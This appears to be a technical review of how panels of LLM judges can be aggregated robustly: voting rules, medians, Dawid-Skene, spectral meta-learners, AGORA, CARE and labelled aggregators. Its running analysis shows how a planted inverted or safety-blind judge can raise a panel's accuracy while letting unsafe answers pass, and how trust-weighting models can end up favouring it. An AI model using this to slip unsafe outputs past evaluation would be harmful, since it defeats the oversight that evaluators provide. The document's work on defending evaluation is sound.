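Now suppose five judges pass or fail each answer and the majority decides. Each sound judge is right 90% of the time, and the judges' errors are independent. Replace one sound judge with a planted judge that is right with probability q. The other four settle the vote correctly by themselves when at least three of them are right, which happens 94.77% of the time. They split two against two 4.86% of the time, and only then does the fifth judge matter. The panel's accuracy is therefore

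0.9477 + 0.0486q

Suppose four judges each give the correct binary verdict 90% of the time, the fifth does so with probability q, and all five err independently. The majority vote is then correct 99.1% of the time if the fifth judge is sound (q = 0.9), 97.2% if it is random (q = 0.5) and 95.3% if it is inverted (q = 0.1).

Suppose 3% of the items are unsafe, and the safety-blind judge is right on 95% of safe items and wrong on every unsafe one. The judge in the earlier pass-or-fail example still failed 10% of unsafe answers by accident. This one is also slightly more accurate on safe items, as a judge with a simpler task might be. The table gives overall accuracy and the *false-safe rate*, the share of unsafe items that the panel passes as safe.

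| Sound judges replaced | Inverted: accuracy | Random: accuracy | Safety-blind: accuracy | Safety-blind: false-safe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 0.9% |
| One | 95.3% | 97.2% | 99.2% | 5.2% |
| Two | 77.5% | 91.8% | 98.8% | 27.1% |
| Three | 22.5% | 80.0% | 96.7% | 100% |

(Own calculations.)

One safety-blind judge raises the panel's accuracy but makes the panel about six times as likely to pass an unsafe item. The panel's false-safe rate is then slightly higher than the 4.7% that an inverted judge would cause. With three safety-blind judges, the panel passes every unsafe item, yet its overall accuracy is higher than with a single inverted judge.

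The small rise in accuracy depends on the judge being better than the others on safe items. If it were right on 90% of them, as the others are, accuracy would drop by 0.13 percentage points, or a little more than one extra error per 1,000 items. That drop would be too small to notice in an overall accuracy figure.

These calculations assume that the judges' errors are independent. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) makes the same assumption to bound how often a majority vote on a clear-cut item reverses after a change that should make no difference. For five judges that each reverse with average probability u, the bound is 10u³. Applied to errors, it gives 1% for the clean panel, close to the exact 0.86%. With one inverted judge, the average error rate is 26% and the bound rises to 17.6%, far above the exact 4.7%, so it is a poor guide to a panel with one very bad member. As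 evidence of independence, the paper reports that any two judges both reversed fewer than 20% of the items that at least one of them reversed. Errors could still be correlated, because for two independent judges that each reversed 10% of items, that share would be only about 5%. Real panels may therefore do worse than the table indicates.

### Changing how many votes it takes

A developer who worries mainly about unsafe items can lower the number of judges needed to reject an item. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested this on 14 AI judges that tended to accept invalid outputs, a naturally occurring fault similar to safety-blindness. On six models whose outputs humans had labelled, the worst single judge had a maximum error of 17.6%. A majority vote only reduced this to 14.8%, because most judges were lenient in the same way. After the researchers repaired missing data, allowing any four of the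 14 judges to reject an output reduced the maximum error to 2.8%.

Letting any two judges reject an answer helps the five-judge panel in the same way. Compared with a majority vote, it lowers the false-safe rate from 5.2% to 0.4% with one safety-blind judge and from 27.1% to 2.8% with two. But the clean panel now rejects 8.1% of good answers instead of 0.9%, and a panel with one inverted judge rejects 31%, because the rule also gives more power to judges that wrongly reject answers.

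Another option is to let the panel return no verdict. *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) calculates the chance of a correct answer, an incorrect answer and no consensus for any required number of votes. Suppose the five-judge panel needs four matching votes. With one inverted judge, the panel gives a wrong verdict on only 0.3% of items but no verdict on 31%. With one safety-blind judge, it passes 0.4% of unsafe items and leaves 34% undecided. The damage shows up as more work for whoever reviews the undecided items, which is much easier to notice than a wrong verdict.

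When judges only pass or fail items, replacing a majority vote with a mean or a median does not change the panel's verdict. If a pass is 1 and a fail is 0, the median of an odd number of verdicts is the majority verdict, and the mean is above one half exactly when most judges pass the item. The three rules can differ only when judges give scores on a longer scale.

### Breakdown points

*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017), a paper on training models across many machines, proves that one bad machine can force a weighted average to any value by reporting a number that offsets the others. Similarly, if four judges give scores of 2, 2, 3 and 4, a fifth can raise the mean to 5 by giving a 14. The mean of N scores therefore has a breakdown point of 1/N. The result also applies to fitted trust weights, unless the bad judge's weight is zero.

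The trimmed mean is a compromise between the mean and the median, which breaks only when about half of the scores are bad. *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (2026) defines it as the average of the values left after discarding the τ largest and τ smallest, and its guarantee requires τ to be at least the number of bad inputs. *Robust Decision Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (2024) supports using it when the share of bad experts has a known limit. A truncated mean is then the best way to combine the experts' forecasts into a probability, judged by worst-case performance in absolute error, while plain averaging is best when there are no bad experts.

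Developers rarely know that limit in advance. If they trim too little, bad scores survive, and if they trim too much, they discard good ones. Acharya and colleagues give this as their reason for preferring the *geometric median*, which needs no such setting and works on several scores at once. If each judge scores several attributes, such as helpfulness and safety, its scores define a point in space. The geometric median is the point z with the smallest total distance to all the judges' points y₁, …, y_N:

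minimise ‖z − y₁‖ + ‖z − y₂‖ + … + ‖z − y_N‖

A computer finds the geometric median by starting at the mean. It then weights each judge by 1 divided by the judge's distance from the current estimate, recalculates the weighted mean, and repeats until the estimate stops moving. This takes microseconds. Unlike a fitted trust weight, these weights start over with each item, so a judge that was far off on one answer has full influence on the next.

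The *coordinate-wise median* is simpler. It takes the ordinary median of each attribute separately. The table shows how many bad judges it takes to break each rule.

| Rule | Breakdown point | Three judges | Five judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1/N | 1 | 1 |
| Trimmed mean, one score dropped at each end | 2/N | 2 | 2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | N/2, rounded up, divided by N | 2 | 3 |
| Geometric median | N/2, rounded up, divided by N | 2 | 3 |

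With three judges, dropping the highest and lowest scores is the same as taking the median. Adding a fourth judge doesn't help the median withstand more bad judges, since two are enough to break it in either case.

For the geometric median there is also a bound on the damage below the breakdown point. Acharya and colleagues use a result by the statistician Stanislav Minsker. If a share α of the judges is bad and the rest are within a distance r of the truth, the geometric median is within

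r(1 − α) / √(1 − 2α)

of the truth, wherever the bad scores are. This is 1.03r with one bad judge in five and 1.15r with one in three, and it grows without limit as α approaches one half.

One judge can change the result even under a rule with a high breakdown point. Suppose five judges give an answer 1, 1, 1, 5 and 5. Replacing one of the 1s with a 5 moves the median from 1 to 5, the entire length of the scale, while the mean moves only from 2.6 to 3.4. Medians protect against a bad judge when the sound judges agree, but sound judges may disagree on unsafe answers that look helpful. A robust rule can also discard the one correct judge as an outlier. If only one judge spots the danger and the scores are 1, 4, 4, 4 and 4, the median and the trimmed mean are both 4.

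### Two kinds of median for several attributes

When judges score safety as a separate attribute, the choice between the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median matters. Suppose two sound judges score an answer's helpfulness and safety as (3, 2) and (5, 2), and a safety-blind judge gives it (4, 5). The mean and both medians put helpfulness at 4. The safety score is 3.0 under the mean, 2.0 under the coordinate-wise median and 2.58 under the geometric median. If the blind judge could give a safety score of 500, the mean would rise to 168 and neither median would change. But the coordinate-wise median is better here, because its safety score depends only on the judges' safety scores.

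The difference can be larger when each judge has a different blind spot. If the true scores on three attributes are (4, 4, 4) and three judges give (1, 4, 4), (4, 1, 4) and (4, 4, 1), the coordinate-wise median recovers (4, 4, 4) exactly. The judges' three points form an equilateral triangle, so their geometric median is its centre, (3, 3, 3), which is also their mean. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018), another paper on distributed training, uses the same pattern of one bad value per attribute to prove that both averaging and any rule that picks one participant's whole set of values fail.

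Acharya and colleagues argue the opposite. In their example the true scores are (2.5, 2.5) and a bad judge gives (0, 5). They say each number is plausible by itself, so the coordinate-wise median gives no sign of a problem, while the geometric median takes into account that the combination is far from everyone else's. The example is less damaging than it sounds, because a median can resist a bad score without identifying it as unusual. If three sound judges give (2.4, 2.5), (2.5, 2.6) and (2.6, 2.4), the coordinate-wise median with the bad judge included is (2.45, 2.55), which is within 0.05 of the true score on each coordinate.

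In their experiments, the geometric median does outperform the coordinate-wise median when bad scores are random extremes. This is probably because, with two sound judges and one extreme one, the coordinate-wise median is always the sound score nearer to the extreme, while the geometric median usually falls between the two sound scores and so averages out some of their noise. When each judge gives only one score per answer, the two medians are identical.

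### The RoPoLL experiments

Acharya and colleagues ran the largest published test of these rules on AI judges. They call the geometric median of a panel RoPoLL, for "robust panel of LLM judges". They ran 13 open-weight judges with 4 to 675 billion parameters on three benchmarks. They used 1,000 items each from HelpSteer 2, scored on five attributes, and UltraFeedback, scored on four. For each HelpSteer 3 item, they used a single number from −4 to 4 for how strongly a judge preferred one answer to another. They then formed four panels of three judges each and compared the mean, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median.

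To simulate failures, they replaced individual scores at rates from 10% to 50%. Each replacement was an all-zero score, the inverse of the true score, a random extreme on each attribute, or a value far outside the scale. They measured the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, which penalises large mistakes heavily.

| Replacement scores | Rate | Geometric median compared with the mean |
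|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | Error up to 6.4% higher, typically 0.9% |
| Zeros or inverted scores | Up to 50% | Errors within 0.3 points of each other |
| Random extremes | 30% | Error about 19% lower (1.18 against 1.45) |
| Far outside the scale | 40% | Error of about 9.2 against 4,951 |
| True score plus mild noise | Various | Mean slightly better |

(The figures for random extremes and for scores outside the scale are from HelpSteer 2, each for one of the four panels.)

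The 19% is the fairest measure of what the aggregator contributes, because both rules used the same three judges. A more striking claim is that a panel with 38 billion parameters had an error of 1.18, compared with 1.55 for the single 675-billion-parameter judge. But much of that gap comes from having a panel at all, because a single judge has no others to offset a corrupted score. In the abstract in the paper's conference listing, Acharya and colleagues claim that the geometric median reduces error 10- to 1,000-fold on both random extremes and scores outside the scale. The experiments support that only for scores outside the scale.

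The mild-noise experiment was a control. The mean is the best rule for unbiased noise, so if real judges were merely imprecise, there would be little reason to give it up. The result agrees with that theory. All three rules improved because the added noise was smaller than the clean panels' own error, which was around 1 on HelpSteer 2, so the planted judges were more accurate than the ones they replaced.

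Using the geometric median does little harm on a clean panel, so it would be worth using to protect against random extremes. Its advantage nearly disappears when inverted scores are scattered at random across the panel.

### Two bad scores out of three

Acharya and colleagues say the gap is small for zeros and inverted scores because such corruption can leave the mean unchanged when the bad score is at the midpoint of the scale. This doesn't fit their own formula for the mean's bias, or average error. If a share α of scores is bad and the bad scores average μ, the bias is α(μ − y). Inverted scores average K − y, so their bias is α(K − 2y). Random extremes average K/2, so by this formula they bias the mean half as much as inverted scores do, rather than more.

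A better explanation is that two corrupted scores on the same item can outvote the one sound score. When each score is corrupted with probability r, the chance that most of a panel's scores on an item are corrupted is as follows.

| Share of bad scores | Three judges | Five judges |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 1% |
| 20% | 10% | 6% |
| 30% | 22% | 16% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

(Own calculations. They assume that scores go bad independently.)

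Larger panels help only slowly at high rates. With 13 judges and 40% bad scores, the majority is still corrupt on 23% of items.

No rule is reliable in these cases. *Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (2022) proves this for rankings built from votes. If half of the voters are bad, they can vote as honest voters would if a different ranking were true, so the combined votes look the same whichever of the two rankings is true.

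The damage depends on whether the bad scores agree with each other. Two inverted scores for the same item are both K − y on every attribute, and two parser failures are both zero. When two of three points coincide, the geometric median is at their shared location, so it returns the bad score exactly, while the mean moves only two thirds of the way there. With five attributes, two random extreme scores match on all of them only once in 32 times, so the geometric median usually stays away from both.

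This can be made precise if the sound judges are exactly right and every bad score is the same distance D from the truth, in the same direction. In a panel of three, the mean squared error is

- for the mean, D²(r + 2r²)/3;
- for either median, D²(3r² − 2r³).

The mean and the medians have the same RMSE when r is one sixth. The medians do better at lower rates and the mean at higher ones. At 10% the RMSE is 0.20D for the mean and 0.17D for the medians, and at 30% it is 0.40D and 0.46D. Noise among the sound judges would favor the mean a little more. This crossover may be why Acharya and colleagues describe the difference as positive for their method in one place and as up to 0.3 in either direction in another.

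With a planted judge, the medians do better than the mean instead. One fully inverted judge in a panel of three corrupts a third of all scores, but never two on the same item, so under the same assumptions the mean has an error of 0.33D and the medians have none. If the same third of bad scores is scattered at random over the three judges, the errors are 0.43D for the mean and 0.51D for the medians. The better aggregator can therefore differ between two tests with the same contamination rate, and only a test with scattered failures shows what happens when sound judges are in the minority.

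### How far the error can go

The RoPoLL paper's main theoretical result is a proof that any contamination can bias the mean by any amount, however many judges there are. One judge with a contamination rate above zero is enough, because the proof allows its bad scores to be as far from the truth as necessary. If that judge is bad with probability α, shifting the mean of N judges by B requires bad scores that are off by NB/α, so the required error grows with the number of judges.

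Bad judges can shift the mean without limit only if scores are unbounded. On a scale of length K, the bias can't exceed αK, where α is the average contamination rate across the panel. If 10% of scores are bad on a scale from 0 to 4, the mean is off by at most 0.4 on average. Extra judges don't reduce this limit if the same share of them is bad. But one bad judge in a panel of N can shift the mean by at most K/N, which shrinks as the panel grows.

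A range check therefore removes the unbounded case, along with the most dramatic result in the experiments. HelpSteer 2 scores run from 0 to 4, so the RMSE of 4,951 and the geometric median's 9.2 were possible only because the aggregator accepted scores outside that range. At a corruption rate of 40%, two or more of the three scores are bad on 35% of items, which helps explain why even the geometric median, a robust rule, had an error more than twice the length of the scale. If the parser had rejected out-of-range scores, the mean would have used the remaining sound scores on most items.

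Explicit range checks are still worth adding. The lowest HelpSteer 2 score in the corpus that Acharya and colleagues released is −1, so their parser let some impossible values through. Parser failures were more common than impossible values, but no judge's failure rate was above 2.4% on HelpSteer 2, and UltraFeedback had almost no failures. At these rates, parser failures alone would very rarely corrupt a majority of the panel's scores if they occurred independently.

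Acharya and colleagues attribute the highest failure rate on HelpSteer 3, 33%, to the smallest judge, Gemma-4B. But their workshop version has a chart of the 13 judges, including Gemma-4B, in which no rate is above 16%. The rates in the chart also average 3.38%, the same as the reported average for that group, which would be higher if one of the rates were 33%. If the chart is right, the 33% belongs to one of the three Claude models that they also ran on HelpSteer 3. A nominal corruption rate of 30% would then make at most 41% of any open-weight judge's scores bad, rather than the 53% implied by the rate given for Gemma-4B.

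The number of HelpSteer 3 items is similarly inconsistent. The longer version of the paper describes a set of 2,017, but according to its table of the released data and the workshop version, the evaluation used a slice of 100. A chart of 1,504 judge scores supports the smaller number, since 16 judges would produce that many on 100 items after 96 parser failures. With so few items, an RMSE of 1.85 has a standard error of about 0.13 (own estimate, assuming normally distributed errors). The panel's error on this benchmark stays between roughly 1.8 and 2.0 under zeros, inverted scores and random extremes at every rate. Comparing aggregators on the same items cancels some of the sampling noise, but small differences between them on HelpSteer 3 are weak evidence. Each item also has only one score, so the geometric median is just the ordinary median, and the benchmark can't test whether considering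 several attributes together helps.

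## Expected damage to aggregators that learn which judges to trust

A vote or a mean gives a planted judge as much influence as any other judge. With a fitted model, the damage depends on whether the judge's trust weight reflects its flaw. (The calculations are the author's own except where a source is named.)

### How much a verdict should count

Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time on good and bad answers alike. It passes 90% of the good answers and 10% of the bad ones, so a pass is nine times as likely if the answer is good. If the judges' errors are independent, these ratios multiply from judge to judge, and their logarithms add up. The ideal weight for a judge that is right with probability p is therefore the log-odds

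w = ln(p / (1 − p))

A pass adds w to the answer's total and a fail subtracts w. If good and bad answers are equally common, the answer passes when the total is above zero.

The sound judge, which is right 90% of the time, gets a weight of ln 9, or +2.2. An inverted judge that is right 10% of the time gets ln(1/9), or −2.2, and a random judge gets ln 1, which is 0. The negative weight makes the inverted judge useful, because its pass counts against an answer as much as a sound judge's fail does. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2013) gives a general formula for judges whose error rates differ between good and bad answers. That formula doubles all these weights, so the sound judge gets 4.4, but the verdicts are the same.

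Some models don't allow negative weights, so they can only reduce an inverted judge's influence by moving its weight towards zero. The table compares models with and without negative weights for a panel of five, in which sound judges are right 90% of the time and inverted ones 10%.

| Inverted judges among the five | Plain vote | Weights can't be negative (muting) | Weights can be negative (flipping) |
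|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| One | 95.3% | 97.2% | 99.1% |
| Two | 77.5% | 97.2% | 99.1% |
| Three | 22.5% | 2.8% | 0.9% |

(Own calculations of accuracy, with ties broken at random. They assume that the model has learned the weights perfectly, except for which side is right.)

With one inverted judge, a model that flips that judge's verdicts recovers all the accuracy the vote lost, and a model that mutes the judge recovers half. With three inverted judges, both models do worse than the vote because, without labels, they have to assume that most judges are sound. They therefore treat the three inverted judges as sound and mute or flip the two sound ones.

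### Dawid and Skene's error tables

Dawid and Skene's model has to estimate two unknowns at once. If the true categories were known, it would be easy to count each judge's errors, and if the error rates were known, it would be easy to work out the likely categories. The model alternates between the two:

1. Guess each item's category, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true and count how often each judge passes the items in each category. These counts form the judge's error table. Also count how common each category is.
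3. Use the error tables to recalculate the probability that each item is good.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, now with probabilities instead of guesses, until the results stop changing.

Statisticians call step 2 the M-step and step 3 the E-step. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) applies this statistical model to AI annotators and uses a separate table for each combination of AI model and prompt.

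With one inverted judge among five, the first majority vote is right on 95.3% of items. The inverted judge agrees with that vote on 14.7% of items and each sound judge on 90.2%, which gives weights of −1.8 and +2.2. The weighted verdicts are right 99.1% of the time. In the next round the inverted judge's estimated accuracy falls to 9.8%, close to its true 10%. (This simplifies the method by using firm verdicts instead of probabilities.)

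With two inverted judges, accuracy rises from 77.5% to 97.2% and then to 99.1%. With three, it falls from 22.5% to 2.8% and then to 0.9%. Each round moves the verdicts further in the direction the first vote leaned.

The model's confidence doesn't reveal this flip. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* predicts which verdicts are wrong using the entropy of Dawid-Skene's probabilities, which measures how uncertain the model is about an item. Swapping the two categories leaves the entropy unchanged, as the paper notes, so a model that is wrong about nearly everything looks as confident as one that is right about nearly everything.

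In a small panel, a planted judge also looks better than it is because its own vote counts toward the consensus used to grade it. An inverted judge that is right 10% of the time appears to be right 14.7% of the time when the first vote includes five judges, and 27% when it includes three. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) found a severe case of this in simulations with some adversarial annotators. It compared Dawid-Skene with a simpler vote that gives each annotator one reliability weight, up to a cap. With three votes per item, the adversarial annotators received weights near the cap, and the weighted vote gave the same results as a plain majority. According to the paper, this probably happened because each annotator supplied a third of the consensus used to grade them, and that consensus was wrong on a fifth of the items.

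Dawid-Skene was six to seven points more accurate than the majority vote in the same simulations. Without adversarial annotators, the gain was only 3.0 to 3.5 points, so about half of the larger gain came from handling adversarial annotators. But the simulated annotators voted independently, as Dawid and Skene's model assumes.

### Trust from pairs of judges

Parisi and colleagues avoid the initial guess. They code a pass as +1 and a fail as −1 and calculate the covariance of each pair of judges, which shows how far their verdicts rise and fall together. If two judges' errors are independent, their covariance is

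(2π₁ − 1)(2π₂ − 1)(1 − b²)

Here π is a judge's *balanced accuracy*, the average of its accuracy on good answers and its accuracy on bad ones, and b is the share of good answers minus the share of bad ones. If half of the answers are good, b is zero, and two judges that are right 90% of the time have a covariance of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A sound judge and an inverted one have a covariance of −0.64, and a random judge has zero covariance with every other judge.

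With at least three informative judges, these products determine 2π − 1 for each judge, except that reversing the sign for every judge would give the same products. Parisi and colleagues suggest choosing the signs by assuming that most judges are better than chance, so a majority of inverted judges would flip this model's estimates too. Their aggregator, the *spectral meta-learner*, weights each vote by 2π − 1, which is 0.8 for the sound judge, −0.8 for the inverted one and 0 for the random one.

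They also studied cartels, which are groups of malicious classifiers that all try to predict the same false target instead of the truth. If that target is unrelated to the truth, the meta-learner ignores the cartel given enough items, as long as the sum of (2π − 1)² over the honest judges is larger than the sum over the cartel's members. Here π is accuracy at predicting the truth for honest judges, and at predicting the false target for cartel members.

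In simulations with 100 classifiers and 600 questions, the meta-learner was still almost perfect when a fifth of the classifiers belonged to a cartel. Majority voting and a Dawid-Skene-type model that started from the majority vote were both far from perfect. With a cartel of 33 classifiers, the Dawid-Skene-type model sometimes got stuck at a poor local optimum. It worked better when it started from the meta-learner's verdicts.

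A tester can accidentally create a cartel by giving several random judges the same seed. Three such judges give identical scores, so each predicts the shared target perfectly and their sum is 3. Four sound judges that are right 90% of the time reach only 4 × 0.64 = 2.56. The meta-learner would therefore follow the random judges, even though the sound ones are in the majority. Each random judge needs its own seed to keep its scores independent, unless the tester wants to simulate a fault that judges share.

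### AGORA's planted judges

AGORA, the model proposed by Ahn, uses item response theory, which psychologists developed to score exams. If an item's hidden quality is θ, the chance that a judge gives it a score of at least k is

P(score ≥ k) = σ(αθ − βₖ)

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, α is the judge's sensitivity and each βₖ is a threshold on the judge's scale. If α is 2 and βₖ is 0, the chance rises from 12% at θ = −1 to 88% at θ = 1. If α is 0.01, it stays at about 50% whatever the quality. The thresholds account for strictness, so a judge that is harsh but ranks answers well does little harm.

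A judge's influence is roughly proportional to α². AGORA also uses a horseshoe prior, which assumes that some judges may be nearly useless. This prior pulls weak sensitivities towards zero but leaves strong ones mostly unchanged. Across three benchmarks, the resulting trust weights had correlations of 0.65 to 0.82 with the judges' agreement with humans, although the model had no human labels.

The table shows how rank correlation with human scores changed when Ahn added up to eight random judges to pools of five or seven real ones.

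| Aggregator | News summaries (SummEval) | Dialogue replies (Topical-Chat) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Fell from 0.536 to 0.436 | Fell from 0.703 to 0.612 |
| Dawid-Skene | Fell from 0.533 to 0.469 | Fell from 0.697 to 0.671 |
| AGORA | Stayed between 0.543 and 0.562 | Stayed between 0.689 and 0.712 |

(The figures are averages over groups of pools with similar unevenness, so the end points don't correspond exactly to zero and eight random judges.)

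AGORA stayed accurate even though the random judges outnumbered the real ones in some pools. An inverted majority would have reversed its scale, but independent random judges don't agree with each other, so they create no competing pattern for the model to fit.

Dawid-Skene declined partly because each set had only 50 items, too few to fill its error tables. On a five-point scale, each judge's table has 25 cells, whereas AGORA needs only five numbers per judge. With 50 items, 86% of the cells had fewer than five observations, compared with 25% with all 1,600 summaries. The version Ahn used also treats the scores as unordered labels, so it ignores that a 4 is closer to a 5 than to a 1. For pass-or-fail verdicts, a judge's table has only two independent numbers, so Dawid-Skene may handle random judges much better.

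The experiment with mirrored judges was much smaller. With two of them in the pool, AGORA's correlation fell from 0.554 to 0.535 on SummEval and from 0.705 to 0.680 on Topical-Chat. Without the horseshoe prior, the drops were slightly larger (0.024 and 0.034). AGORA can't reverse the mirrored judges' scores, but if it had ignored them, its correlation should have barely changed, because all the original judges were still in the pool. The mirrored judges must have kept some influence or disturbed the estimates for the others. Part of the drop could also come from using fewer items, since Ahn specifies the full set only for the clean figures.

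Ahn doesn't report how the mean or Dawid-Skene did with mirrored judges, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a model with negative weights would have done better. On the clean pool, a spectral meta-learner baseline reached 0.548 on SummEval, compared with 0.521 for the mean and 0.556 for AGORA.

AGORA's scale can also end up reversed. To prevent this, the software checks that its quality estimates correlate positively with the mean score and reverses them if they don't. But if inverted judges dominate the mean, this check produces a reversed scale.

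### Why a safety-blind judge earns more trust

Return to the earlier example in which 3% of items are unsafe. A safety-blind judge is right on 95% of the safe items and wrong on every unsafe one, so its overall accuracy is

0.97 × 95% + 0.03 × 0% = 92.2%

A sound judge that is right 90% of the time on everything is less accurate overall than the safety-blind judge, so it gets a lower log-odds weight (2.20 versus 2.46). The safety-blind judge also looks better without labels, because it agrees with a sound judge on 83.7% of items, while two sound judges agree on 82%.

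The safety-blind judge's extra weight changes no verdicts on unsafe items in a five-judge panel with four sound judges. The panel still fails an unsafe item if at least three sound judges do, so the false-safe rate stays at 5.2%, the same as for a plain vote. In a four-judge panel, the extra weight breaks ties. If two sound judges fail an unsafe item while the third sound judge and the safety-blind judge pass it, the weighted vote passes the item. This raises the false-safe rate to 27%, compared with 15% when ties are broken by coin flip.

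The problem gets worse when unsafe items are rarer. If only 1% of items are unsafe and the safety-blind judge is perfect on the rest, it is right 99% of the time and gets a weight of 4.6. When three sound judges flag an unsafe item and the fourth passes it, the net weight for flagging is 4.4, so the safety-blind judge can overrule them. The five-judge panel would then pass 34% of unsafe items.

An error table can represent this flaw only if it has a category for unsafe items. The table below compares two ways of defining the categories. For the second, suppose 50% of the answers are good, 47% are bad for ordinary reasons and 3% are bad only because they are unsafe.

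| Categories | Safety-blind judge's accuracy in each | Balanced accuracy | Spectral weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe or unsafe | 95% and 0% | 47.5% | −0.05 |
| Good or bad | 95% and 89% | 92.2% | 0.84 |
| Either, for a sound judge | 90% and 90% | 90% | 0.80 |

(Own calculations.)

Both Dawid-Skene and the spectral meta-learner can detect that a safety-blind judge is nearly useless if the panel is deciding whether answers are safe. When the panel is deciding whether answers are good, unsafe answers are only a small share of the bad ones, so the judge's confusion matrix looks like that of a slightly lenient judge, and the meta-learner gives it more weight than a sound judge. The result for cartels doesn't cover this case, because it requires the cartel's target to be unrelated to the truth, and safety-blind judges share the target "good apart from safety", which is correct on 97% of items.

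Even with the right categories, the test set needs enough unsafe items. In the safe-or-unsafe case, the covariance is 0.075 between two sound judges and −0.005 between a sound judge and the safety-blind one. With 1,000 items, Parisi and colleagues' formula for sampling error gives standard errors of about 0.02 and 0.01, so the difference is clear. With 100 items, only about three of them unsafe, the standard errors are 0.06 and 0.03, and the difference could easily be noise.

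Simulations support giving each category its own error rate. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* found that Dawid-Skene's lead over the majority vote grew to between 8.7 and 10.8 points when annotators missed positives more often than they raised false alarms. A safety-blind judge, which misses unsafe items, is a more extreme case of the same lopsided error.

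Dawid-Skene may not give cautious verdicts even with the right error tables, because it also uses how rare each category is. With 3% of items unsafe and five sound judges, it calls an item unsafe only if at least four judges do, so it passes 8.1% of unsafe items. If a safety-blind judge replaces one of the five and the model learns that judge's error table correctly, agreement from three of the other four is enough, and the false-safe rate falls to 5.2%. Total errors still rise, from 0.3% to 0.5% of all items, because false alarms become more common. To catch more unsafe items, a developer has to reject items at a lower probability of being unsafe. Rejecting anything with at least a 3% chance of being unsafe would cut the false-safe rate to 0.4%, but would also reject about 5% of safe items.

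Most importantly, enough judges on the panel need to be able to recognise unsafe items. If only two can, there is only one informative covariance, which can't determine two unknown accuracies. Three such judges are enough in theory, but if safety-blind judges outnumber them, Dawid-Skene starts from a majority vote that passes nearly every unsafe item.

Real panels can share a weakness of this kind. In *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, Ahmed, Sahai and Leong had 14 models, apparently the same 14 that *Beyond Consensus* studied, assess feedback on 366 faulty student programs. The judges recognised more than 96% of correct feedback but less than 25% of incorrect feedback. If 3% of the feedback were incorrect, a judge with those rates would be right 94% of the time and would look excellent. Comparing the judges with each other wouldn't reveal the weakness, because they all had it.

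### Judges that make the same mistakes

Dawid-Skene and the spectral meta-learner both assume that judges err independently given an item's true category. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) argues that this assumption fits AI judges poorly, because overlapping training data, similar architectures and reused prompts lead them to fail in many of the same ways.

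The evidence on real judges is mixed. Kohli found that Dawid-Skene was right on 70.7% of items from MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, while a majority vote was right on 72.0%. Weighting judges by their accuracy on labelled items raised the vote's accuracy by only 0.2 points. On another of Kohli's four datasets, Dawid-Skene did slightly better than the vote.

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger failure, using 11 to 20 small models as judges. On PKU-SAFER, where judges choose the safer of two answers, Dawid-Skene was right 54.8% of the time, close to guessing, while a majority vote was right 69.8% of the time. On CivilComments, a set of online comments, Dawid-Skene did better than the vote, at 73.5% to 69.1%. Nobody had planted a bad judge in these panels, so a contamination test on PKU-SAFER would start from an aggregator that was already doing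 badly.

CARE is designed to handle errors that judges share. It assumes that judges' scores depend on an answer's true quality and also on *confounders*, such as length or style, that influence several judges. It first separates direct links between particular judges from patterns that run through many judges' scores. It then has to identify which of these broad patterns reflects quality. By default, the version for numerical scores selects the strongest, on the assumption that confounders are usually weaker or affect only some of the judges.

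CARE's default rule could go wrong in a panel with safety-blind judges. If only two of five judges notice danger, their shared low scores on unsafe answers form a weak pattern that affects only some of the judges. The rule would treat this pattern as a confounder, and the aggregator would remove the information it should use to mark unsafe answers down. Zhao and colleagues recognise that the strongest pattern may not reflect quality and suggest using a small set of human-rated items to identify the one that does. Here, that set would have to include unsafe answers.

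In the researchers' tests, CARE reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with a majority vote. On PKU-SAFER, CARE's version for categories and preferences reached 73.1%, slightly below the 73.5% of MACE, a crowdsourcing model that looks for spammers. The researchers didn't plant a flawed judge in any of the tests. In one experiment, they added emojis or a fake citation to answers and measured how much the combined scores changed. CARE's scores changed least, by 0.23 points for fake citations, compared with 0.33 for the mean. In another, they added simple programs as extra judges, creating 30 that they expected to be biased. Eight of these improved CARE's results, but a search had selected those eight because they improved accuracy on labelled data, so the experiment doesn't show how a harmful program would affect CARE.

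### Learning from labelled data

Labels remove the need for a sound majority. If human ratings are low whenever a judge's scores are high, a model can learn to read that judge backwards, even if every judge on the panel is inverted. One of the aggregators that Sprejer and colleagues trained is a *generalised additive model* (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each judge:

predicted rating = s₁(x₁) + s₂(x₂) + … + s₁₀(x₁₀)

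Here x₁ is the first judge's score and s₁ is the curve the model has learned for it. The curve would slope downwards for an inverted judge and be flat for a random one.

The model can only learn such a curve if the planted judge is present during training. If a judge becomes inverted afterwards, the model applies the old curve to the new scores, and the damage depends on how much weight it gave that judge. In a plain or weighted average, inverting a judge shrinks the differences between answers by twice that judge's share of the total weight. With five equally weighted judges, the differences shrink by 40%. If the inverted judge has 40% of the weight, they shrink by 80%, and if it has more than half, the ranking reverses. A fitted model that relies heavily on its best judge is therefore more vulnerable than a plain mean if that judge fails after training.

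Sprejer and colleagues report that their models remained stable when judges' scales were distorted, which they attribute to the models learning during training how each judge uses the scale. That explanation would require the training data to include the distorted scores. The distortions also preserved the order of the scores, and the published experiments don't appear to include an inverted or a safety-blind judge.

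Faustino, one of the paper's authors, proposed such a test in a post on the Alignment Forum. He asked what would happen if one judge had a rubric with instructions to ignore safety, and whether a trained aggregator could learn to treat a bad judge's high scores as low ones. He lists this as future work and gives no results.

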